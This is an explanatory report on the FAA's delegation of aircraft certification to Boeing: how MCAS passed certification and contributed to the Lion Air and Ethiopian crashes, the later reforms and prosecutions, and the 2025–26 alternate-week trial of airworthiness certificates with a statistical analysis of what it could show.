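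Employees told the investigators that managers had overturned a staff recommendation to remove the administrator Boeing had chosen for its ODA. They also complained that managers had mishandled possible conflicts of interest. The employees thought these decisions showed that managers were too close to Boeing. Many said they had suffered retaliation for speaking up.

The investigators confirmed the lack of support, but the explanation came from the employees. A manager can have good reasons for rejecting a recommendation to remove someone, and Robison does not mention any unsafe design that the FAA approved because of these disputes. The memo was still a serious warning, because the usual answer to worries about a unit member's independence is that FAA engineers can step in, and these engineers said their own managers stopped them.

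The FAA also did not know how many people it needed to supervise Boeing. In 2015 Boeing was the only ODA holder with a dedicated FAA oversight office, which had about 40 staff. The agency had left that office out of its model for estimating staffing needs because Boeing was so large and unusual. It planned to add the office later that year.

### Europe's approval of design organisations

EASA handles the same shortage of public engineers differently. A company that wants a type certificate for an airliner normally needs a design organisation approval, which covers its system for designing aircraft and checking that they meet the rules. The approval gives the company certain privileges, such as approving its own minor design changes. EASA still issues the type certificate and chooses which of the company's evidence to examine.

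The European company uses these privileges in its own name. An Airbus engineer who checks a colleague's compliance report is working for Airbus, whereas a Boeing unit member doing similar work is acting for the FAA. The European arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible for a mistake, and it avoids asking the applicant's employees to represent the regulator. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the engineer's employer still benefits from a favourable finding.

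Congress created a similar option for the United States in 2003, when it authorized the FAA to issue design organization certificates starting in 2010. In its 2005 rule, the FAA explained that such a certificate would give a company privileges similar to those of a delegated organisation. The main legal difference is that the company could appeal the loss of its certificate to the NTSB, which an ODA holder cannot do if it loses its delegation.

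The FAA therefore has more legal power over an ODA holder than it would have over the holder of a design organization certificate. Its practical ability to use that power depends on whether it could manage without the company's help. If the FAA ended a large manufacturer's ODA, FAA engineers would have to make thousands of findings themselves or let the company's projects stop. The agency can much more credibly threaten to withdraw a single function, such as issuing airworthiness certificates, because its inspectors can do that work themselves.

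## How the 737 MAX flight-control software passed certification

Critics of delegation cite the 737 MAX more often than any other aircraft. The FAA certified it in March 2017 with a flight-control function that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. That function contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed all 346 people on board.

Three official inquiries reconstructed the approval. At the FAA's request, specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA itself examined the flight controls and published the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification but made no recommendations. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months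 on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and obtained about 600,000 pages of records for it.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines so that it would burn less fuel than the previous 737. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) attributes the need for new software to the engines' size and position. Boeing designed the software to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

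The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. As an aircraft approaches a stall, the pilot should have to pull increasingly hard on the control column, so that pilots don't stall by accident. On the MAX, the engine housings produced extra lift at high angles of attack, which tended to push the nose up and reduce the force the pilot needed. Without a correction, the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling rules.

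Boeing's correction was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer. It read the angle of attack from one of two sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots normally make quick changes in pitch by moving the control column, which controls the elevators, hinged surfaces on the back of the stabiliser. The stabiliser is much larger, and if it moves far enough, the elevators cannot compensate.

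Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again. To stop it completely, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor and left them to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave a false reading on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them how to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stabiliser's movements or the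 switches, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The next morning a new crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots kept countering it amid confusing alerts, but they never used the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after about 12 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS activated four times in all. By then the FAA had ordered operators to add instructions about the cutout switches to the flight manual, and the crew used the switches to cut power to the trim motor. But the aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed well down, which made the hand wheel very hard to turn. The pilots restored power to the motor, and MCAS lowered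 the nose again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Two of the three airline flights known to have had this fault crashed, and the third had an extra pilot on its crew. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of Boeing's changes to the aircraft.

### The early design and its severity class

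MCAS was much milder at first. Boeing originally wanted it for tight, high-speed turns that test pilots have to fly but airline pilots almost never do. It could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it activated only under high g-force, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone would not have triggered it.

Boeing told the FAA about this version, but not prominently. At a May 2012 meeting to familiarise the agency with the new aircraft, MCAS took up two lines in 482 slides. Insurance Journal (2020), reporting on the Inspector General's timeline, noted that Boeing had presented MCAS as a minor modification to an existing system.

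Boeing's engineers then rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight and as "hazardous", a more serious class, in extreme manoeuvres. They did not rate it "catastrophic" because they expected pilots to notice and correct it. As a result, the FAA's ban on single failures with catastrophic effects did not apply, and Boeing could rely on one sensor.

A hazardous failure still had to be rarer than about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000, its estimate of the chance that the aircraft would be in the extreme part of its flight envelope at the time. The system could then fail as often as once in 10,000 flight hours and still pass, a rate that a single sensor could easily meet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice. It believed the FAA had intended the 1-in-1,000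 figure to help engineers choose flight tests, not to lower a reliability target.

The assumption about pilots also included a response time. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which Boeing judged a pilot could easily overcome.

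Boeing already had evidence that a pilot might take longer. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers later repeated this finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS requirements, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. The rules didn't require Boeing to tell the FAA. One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but a test pilot in a simulator is probably more alert to trouble than a crew on a routine flight.

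Boeing also had commercial reasons to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the total discount could have approached $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the aircraft's existing speed trim system. They noted in their minutes that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A member of Boeing's ODA unit agreed with the plan.

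### The redesign of March 2016

Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. It raised the limit on the stabiliser's movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed. It also dropped the g-force condition at low speed, because an aircraft can stall without turning hard. After that, one bad angle-of-attack reading was enough to activate the system.

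The new limit made the assumption about pilots much more important. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so the old limit would have stopped it after just over two seconds, however slowly the crew reacted. The new limit let it move for about nine seconds. Two full activations with no correction in between would command five degrees of movement.

Boeing did not update its system safety assessment when it added low-speed settings to the software. The assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which included only the high-speed settings. Boeing added the low-speed settings in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing's engineers reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds could not increase the risk.

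They also concluded that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because they assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. This was probably the most damaging assumption, because a pilot who corrects only part of each movement ends up further out of trim after every cycle.

Boeing could also have found the fault through its analysis of combined failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, that analysis considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already classed this case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore did not re-examine a false reading from just one sensor, which is more likely and was the failure in both crashes.

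Some people at Boeing noticed the danger. In December 2015, a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft on a June 2016 test flight, a unit member raised concerns about false readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the system and gradually end up badly out of trim. Boeing's test pilots and others discounted the concerns, and nobody passed them to the FAA.

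Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told congressional staff that he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

### What the FAA knew, and what pilots could read

Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

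Different parts of the FAA had different pictures of the system at this point, as Insurance Journal reported from the timeline.

| Part of the FAA | What it knew about the redesign before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Flight-test staff | MCAS could act over a wider range of speeds |
| Certification engineers | Boeing had not pointed out the changes to them |
| Training specialists | Boeing had not told the official who agreed to take MCAS out of the manual |

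The Flight Standardization Board therefore compared the old and new 737s without understanding one of the most important differences, and required only the computer-based course that Boeing wanted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that the board couldn't have asked for the missing information because it had no way of knowing that it existed.

Many pilots also had no working alert to warn them when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The approved design included one, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of the fleet did not have. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and a unit member agreed to postpone the correction until 2020. Boeing admitted the problem only after the first crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. Those aircraft did not match their approved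 design, although the FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety.

### How much of the work the FAA delegated

The FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated approval of 79 of the 91 plans, or 87%. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought few other companies could approve any of their own plans.

The safety documents for MCAS were among those the FAA first kept for its own review and later delegated to Boeing, without fully understanding the redesign. This matters more than the percentages.

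The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and only two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. Some of the FAA's engineers were new to the work, so their more experienced colleagues may have had to train them as well as review Boeing's documents and audit its unit.

### Did delegation cause the failure?

The strongest argument against delegation concerns reporting to the FAA. Several unit members knew things about MCAS that the agency needed to know, and at least four knew about the ten-second simulator test. Boeing's procedures required a unit member with a difficult question to try to settle it inside the company first. Members could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify technical points, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

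Unit members may also have kept quiet out of fear. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, at the height of work on the MAX, 39% of the unit members who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered the whole commercial aircraft business, so it doesn't show what happened in the discussions about MCAS. The Inspector General found no pressure cases from those years that related directly to the MAX, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on unit members who worked on it. In November 2018 the FAA took formal action against Boeing over pressure at several sites, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020).

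Most aviation authorities delegate, and the same review team argued that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved and understands what it is delegating. The FAA met neither condition for MCAS. It chose to give up a second look at the system through delegation, partly because it misunderstood what the system did.

### Information that didn't reach the FAA

Boeing could have corrected that idea. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the company did not submit certification documents on the changes, including the large increase in MCAS's power to lower the nose. The FAA made the same complaint in its response to the Inspector General, saying certification relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers".

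The evidence that Boeing failed to inform the FAA is very strong, but it's harder to say how much of the failure was deliberate. The 2013 minutes show that employees wanted to play down MCAS to avoid extra work and training. But Boeing briefed some FAA staff on the system, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the wider speed range, and the company didn't have to share much of its internal analysis. An engineer who wrongly believed that the redesign didn't affect safety would also have seen little reason to update the FAA.

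Communication within the FAA was also poor. If its flight-test staff had told the training specialists about the change, the specialists might have asked why the manual should leave out MCAS. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit, blames gaps in communication and flaws in the FAA's guidance. It found that the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

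### Weak rules about human behaviour

The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so it could pass without anyone hiding anything. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies to support the figure and found none. The three seconds it allowed for pilots to react dated back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify their estimate of how quickly pilots would recognise a failure only if it was shorter than one second.

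The guidance was also meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer to respond than the guidance allowed, even to events they expected. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off other warnings, which may have drawn the pilots' attention away from the stabiliser. Boeing's assessment of unwanted activation did not adequately account for those distractions.

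The FAA already had a rule, section 25.1302, that requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can use cockpit systems safely. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system the rule covered, so it designed no human-factors tests for MCAS. The FAA had very few specialists who might have objected.

This explanation accounts for more of the failure than delegation does, because an FAA engineer who followed the guidance could have accepted the same four-second response time. But it doesn't excuse Boeing, since the engineers who designed MCAS did not follow the company's own instructions to remove a hazard or add protection before relying on pilots.

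Certification requires honest testing as well as better rules. During the MAX's later recertification, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The effect of a 1967 type certificate

Because the MAX was a derivative, the changed product rule covered only the parts Boeing changed and the areas those changes affected. It didn't cover the angle-of-attack sensors, even though they affected MCAS, because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS had no effect on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the assessment.

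Boeing prepared many of its submissions by revising documents from the previous 737, which scattered the description of MCAS across several submissions and made the connection harder to see. Boeing's engineers didn't consider the function novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had an MCAS. The review team disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways.

The derivative route also allowed Boeing to leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing persuaded the FAA that fitting one would be impractical and too expensive. It also argued that differences from the older cockpit might confuse pilots, assuming that MAX crews would have long experience of the previous 737. That assumption was wrong for airlines such as Air Canada, which bought the MAX as their first 737, and for the first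 officer on the Ethiopian flight.

A new type certificate wouldn't necessarily have prevented the accidents. The MAX already had to meet the system safety rule then in force, and a new design could have passed with the same optimistic severity class. Derivative certification mattered mostly because it gave Boeing a reason to keep the old airframe and minimise training. The Inspector General recommended that the FAA update the changed product rule to deal with new technology, and the government's oversight website lists that recommendation as open.

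### Maintenance and pilot training

Accident investigators also found serious faults outside Boeing and the FAA. Indonesia's investigators concluded that a Florida repair shop had left the Lion Air sensor miscalibrated, and that nobody detected the error when a mechanic installed the sensor. The mechanic's photographs of the installation showed a different aircraft. The FAA revoked the shop's certificate in October 2019. The investigators also noted weaknesses in the first officer's training. Mechanics might have kept the jet on the ground if the captain of its previous flight had described that flight fully.

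On the Ethiopian flight, the crew left the engines at take-off power, and the growing speed made the hand wheel harder to turn. The captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash but complained that the report included too little about the crew's performance. The NTSB also thought a bird had probably damaged the sensor.

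All this helps explain why these flights crashed, but sensors break for many reasons, and certification is supposed to ensure that an aircraft survives when one does. The three experienced pilots in the two crews each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that manufacturers should first design aircraft without "inadvertent traps". Better training might well have saved one or both flights, but relying on one sensor would still have been unreasonable.

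### Would an FAA engineer have caught the fault?

If the FAA had kept the MCAS safety documents and given them to one of its own engineers, the engineer would probably still have missed the problem by reading only what Boeing submitted. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the submissions would not have made clear which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Some still described the high-speed version. Boeing sent a summary of its hazard analysis only when the aircraft was ready for the FAA's flight tests, too late to influence the design, and kept the assumptions behind the analysis in internal documents.

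The review team believed that if FAA specialists had understood the details, they would probably have demanded a closer study of this new use of the stabiliser. That study would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. The team thought FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design.

In 2015 and 2016, before either crash, Boeing employees asked about the single sensor and the repeated activations. Their questions are the best evidence that a competent engineer with full information could have recognised the danger, because the reviewers wrote after both crashes and hindsight may have made the fault look easier to find. An FAA engineer who asked the same questions would also have worked for an agency with no commercial interest in the aircraft.

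Even so, the FAA did not always act on its concerns. Its staff had worried that the differences between the old and new 737s might together require more pilot training than a computer-based course. Boeing replied that the guidance didn't call for considering cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. FAA engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't corrected. The agency still let the aircraft fly with revised pilot instructions while Boeing redesigned the software, with the work due on 12 April 2019. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed a month before the redesign was due.

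More FAA involvement would therefore have improved the chances of catching the fault, but it would have worked much better with complete documents and a more realistic rule about pilots. The inquiries broadly agree that Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process then in force. The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The committee's senior Republicans, quoted in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, drew the milder conclusion that the FAA and Boeing needed to re-evaluate their assumptions. The Democrats' conclusion seems closer to the evidence, because the process gave nobody at the FAA a clear opportunity to question those assumptions before the aircraft entered service.

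### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what two of its technical pilots had told the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. The charge did not concern the decision to rely on one sensor or the severity class. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal fine. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

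Forkner was the only person to stand trial. In November 2016, he had messaged a colleague that MCAS was activating at low speed in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors argued that he then concealed what he had learned. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

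The door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, two days before Boeing's settlement was due to expire. That May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, objecting to a diversity requirement for selecting an independent monitor and to the court's small role in supervising the company.

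In May 2025, prosecutors agreed to drop the case without a guilty plea, and Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion to fines, safety improvements and a further $444.5 million for the families. Many relatives of the victims opposed the agreement and wanted a trial. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he did not believe the dismissal served the public interest but that he had no authority to refuse it.

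## How Boeing's delegated authority was limited, tested and restored

While the criminal case went through the courts, Congress and the FAA changed what Boeing's employees could do on the agency's behalf. Congress wrote new rules for companies that design and build airliners, and the FAA took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs and 787s. The FAA returned that power in July 2026, after a trial period in which the agency and the company shared the work.

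### What Congress changed in 2020

Most of the new rules come from the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law on 27 December 2020, 21 months after the Ethiopian crash. The U.S. Congress kept the delegation system but added rules aimed at specific failures in the approval of MCAS.

A manufacturer seeking a new or amended type certificate for an airliner must now send the FAA certain safety-critical information, even if the agency has delegated the related findings. It must describe any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, list the failures it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and disclose any handling problem that would break the rules if software didn't correct it. MCAS fits the first and last of these descriptions almost exactly. The manufacturer must also report new information or design changes that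 would materially alter its earlier submissions, which should cover a change like the March 2016 redesign of MCAS.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the nearly $400 million discount Boeing might have owed Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training. The duty to disclose probably matters more than the fine, because a company can no longer argue that it didn't have to mention such a change. The FAA must also ensure that the manuals explain any such system and how pilots should respond if it fails, so a manufacturer could not omit a future system like MCAS from them.

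Congress restricted this kind of training discount. Until the FAA has set the training for a new airliner, the manufacturer may not offer buyers a rebate that depends on how much training pilots will need. Congress also barred the FAA from rewarding its own staff for meeting certification deadlines.

### Limits on what the FAA can delegate

The rule on critical systems applies to any feature whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic. FAA staff must review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before the agency can delegate a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment for that feature. The FAA can then delegate the rest of the work to the company. It can also delegate tasks that it considers routine without this review.

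This rule would have covered MCAS, because Boeing rated an unwanted activation as hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. But the rule is partly circular. If a manufacturer assumes that pilots will respond quickly, it may rate a failure as only major, and then the FAA does not have to validate that assumption before delegating the work. Congress partly fixed this by requiring FAA staff to review the safety assessment for every significant design change, along with the data and assumptions behind it, but the agency still has to recognise that a change is significant.

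For each new type of airliner, the FAA must also convene a team of specialists in fields such as flight controls, software and human factors. The team recommends which findings the agency should make itself rather than delegate. FAA managers can reject the team's advice, but the agency must answer each recommendation in writing and keep the answer on file.

Congress also gave the FAA three years to revise the process for amending old type certificates. The agency had to decide to what extent certain changes, such as new software to keep an aircraft stable, should rule out an amended certificate. It also had to consider whether a type certificate should eventually become too old to amend.

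### Protection for unit members

Since January 2022, a company that designs aircraft or engines has needed the FAA's approval to add anyone to its ODA unit. The agency has 30 days to decide on each candidate, and it can withdraw its approval at any time. It may let the company appoint someone provisionally during those 30 days, but if the FAA then rejects that person, it must review every decision they made.

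Congress also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work, and the supervisor can be fined personally. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* says interference includes undue pressure, but the definition in section 44742 of the U.S. Code is narrower. It covers "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as threats, and other duties that conflict with the member's work for the FAA. A disappointing performance review might not qualify, although it could keep an engineer quiet just as effectively. The wider ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, which the same act extended to manufacturers, may be more useful in such cases.

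A unit member reports interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the case and its conclusions to the FAA. The employer therefore runs the first inquiry into its own managers. But neither the company nor the FAA may now stop a unit member from talking to the FAA directly. When the MAX was approved, Boeing's procedures allowed direct contact only to clarify technical points. Being able to talk to the FAA directly is probably the most valuable of these protections, because it doesn't depend on proving what a manager intended.

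### The rule on cockpit alerts

Congress also required that, from 27 December 2022, the FAA issue a type certificate for an airliner only if its cockpit alerting system distinguished warnings from less urgent messages and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737 had no such system, and Boeing had not finished certifying two new versions, the MAX-7 and the MAX-10.

Two days after the deadline, Congress amended the rule so that the FAA could certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10 without a modern crew-alerting system. In exchange, it required two improvements across the MAX fleet. One is an additional source of angle-of-attack information, which the aircraft calculates from other measurements. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. An FAA notice (2025) set out how the agency would enforce these requirements.

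There was a reasonable case for the amendment. MAX pilots often move between versions, and a different alerting system in two of them could itself cause mistakes. The fleet-wide changes also deal more directly with the problem on the accident flights, when one bad sensor set off several alarms. But Congress had given manufacturers two years' notice and then relented when a large one missed the deadline, so manufacturers may take its next deadline less seriously.

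### What the expert panel found at Boeing

The act also created a panel to examine companies with an ODA for designing and building airliners, which in practice meant Boeing's commercial aircraft business. Congress specified 24 members, including people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other ODA holders. The panel could publish a finding if ten members endorsed it, but a recommendation needed 18.

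The FAA was supposed to convene the panel within 30 days but took more than two years, and the members first met in March 2023. They reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and its unions. They also held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA employees. The FAA released their report, *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, in February 2024. It contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

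The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had written policies, trained its staff and set up a reporting system called Speak Up, but many employees couldn't explain the company's safety efforts. They distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers about problems. The panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved those informal reports systematically. Managers who set pay and handled discipline could also investigate reports from their own part of the company, which made some employees reluctant to report problems.

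Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in 2021 to separate the unit's administration from the design engineers. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Supervisors could still affect a unit member's salary and ranking for furloughs, and they took part in the annual audit of the member's work for the FAA. Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Others still reported to their old supervisors despite the new organisation chart.

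Boeing gave the panel no figures to show whether its measures to protect unit members were working. Executives' bonuses were a more concrete sign of the company's priorities, with product safety accounting for about 4% of the annual award for 2022.

The panel also criticised the FAA. People the panel interviewed described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either group. Investigators had heard similar complaints in 2012.

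This is good evidence that fear of retaliation existed in Boeing's unit, but it doesn't show how common it was. The panel did not report how many people described retaliation, and non-disclosure agreements kept Boeing's documents out of the report. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them more guarded. Without a similar study of another manufacturer, it is hard to say whether Boeing was unusual. But many of the recommendations, such as keeping a unit member's ordinary supervisor out of the audit, would make sense at any company with an ODA.

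In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the agency and two for both. Yet the Inspector General's audit the following month suggested that the FAA was not keeping track of problems with Boeing's ODA. Gilbert (2024) reported in *DOT IG* that FAA managers had started a request to expand the ODA's functions without knowing that investigations into undue pressure were under way.

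### Which powers Boeing lost and kept

The FAA never suspended Boeing's ODA. It took back one function, and it did so separately for each type of aircraft.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Grants Boeing its first ODAs |
| 2019 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs |
| 2022 | Takes over airworthiness certificates for new 787s; renews the ODA for three years |
| 1 June 2025 | Renews the ODA for another three years |
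| 29 September 2025 | Shares certificates for some MAXs and 787s with Boeing, in alternate weeks |
| 20 July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for all MAXs and 787s |

Withdrawing Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates addressed the problems on the 787 better than those on the MAX. Boeing had built 787s with production defects, which an inspector may be able to find by comparing an aircraft with its drawings. The two MAX crashes came mainly from an error in the approved design, so an FAA inspector could have checked MCAS on every aircraft and found that it matched the type certificate. Issuing the certificates itself did let the FAA examine each MAX more closely as the fleet returned to service, but Boeing's unit kept much of its authority over design.

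Renewals also gave the FAA a form of control. In 2022 Boeing asked for a five-year renewal. A shorter term meant that the FAA would review the authorisation sooner, though the agency depended too heavily on the unit's work to refuse renewal lightly. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* reports that before the 2025 renewal the FAA monitored Boeing's performance in preventing interference with unit members, auditing its own unit and completing projects independently. The agency saw improvement in "most areas", but the article doesn't identify the exceptions. It also reports that the FAA fined Boeing $1.2 million in 2021 over the structure of its unit and undue pressure on the unit's members.

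### The alternate-week trial

The FAA (2025) announced on 26 September 2025 that it and Boeing would take turns issuing certificates from 29 September. Under this arrangement, FAA inspectors would spend more time observing critical stages of assembly. They would also check that mechanics followed the approved design and that employees could report problems without fear.

On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the aircraft it certified and those Boeing certified. It therefore returned full authority to Boeing from the following Monday.

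Alternating by week is a fairly good way to compare the FAA's findings with Boeing's, because a new supplier or a change in the production rate affects both sides about equally. If the FAA had handled all the aircraft in 2025 and Boeing all those in 2026, such a change could have made one side look better. The aircraft came from the same production system, so a large gap between the two sets of findings would have suggested that one group of inspectors was more careful.

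But everybody knew the schedule in advance, so Boeing could have taken extra care during its own weeks or held back a doubtful aircraft until the FAA's turn. There is no evidence that it did either. Extra care would not be a problem in itself, but it might not last once the trial ended, because Boeing knew that its performance would affect the FAA's decision.

The FAA did not publish the number of aircraft, the faults that inspectors found or its definition of "comparable", so outsiders can't check the conclusion. But they can estimate how much a trial of this size could reveal.

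### What 180 good aircraft would show

Boeing was limited to building 42 MAXs a month during most of this period, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026). At that rate it would build 336 in eight months, or 168 for each side to certify, plus some 787s. Suppose, then, that each side certified 180 aircraft, and that nobody found a serious defect in any that Boeing certified.

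That would be a good result, but it would not show that the rate of serious defects was zero. If one aircraft in 60 had such a defect, the chance that a batch of 180 would contain none is 59/60 to the power of 180, or about 5%. Statisticians commonly treat 5% as the cut-off for ruling something out. A batch of 180 with no serious defects is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, which is roughly three divided by the number of aircraft.

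| True rate of serious defects | Chance of none in 180 aircraft | Defective aircraft a year at 42 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% | One every two years |
| 1 in 200 | 41% | 2 or 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 5 |
| 1 in 60 | 5% | 8 |
| 1 in 30 | 0.2% | 17 |

The trial could rule out a very bad inspection system, but the defects that matter most are probably much rarer than one in 60. After the Alaska Airlines blowout, all the other aircraft that inspectors checked had their door-plug bolts. A fault that affects one aircraft in a thousand would probably not appear in the trial.

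Comparing the two sides is even harder than measuring one of them. If serious defects got past the FAA on 2% of aircraft and past Boeing on 4%, a standard statistical test with 180 aircraft on each side would detect the difference only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, each side would need to certify about 1,140 aircraft, which would take four and a half years at 42 a month between them.

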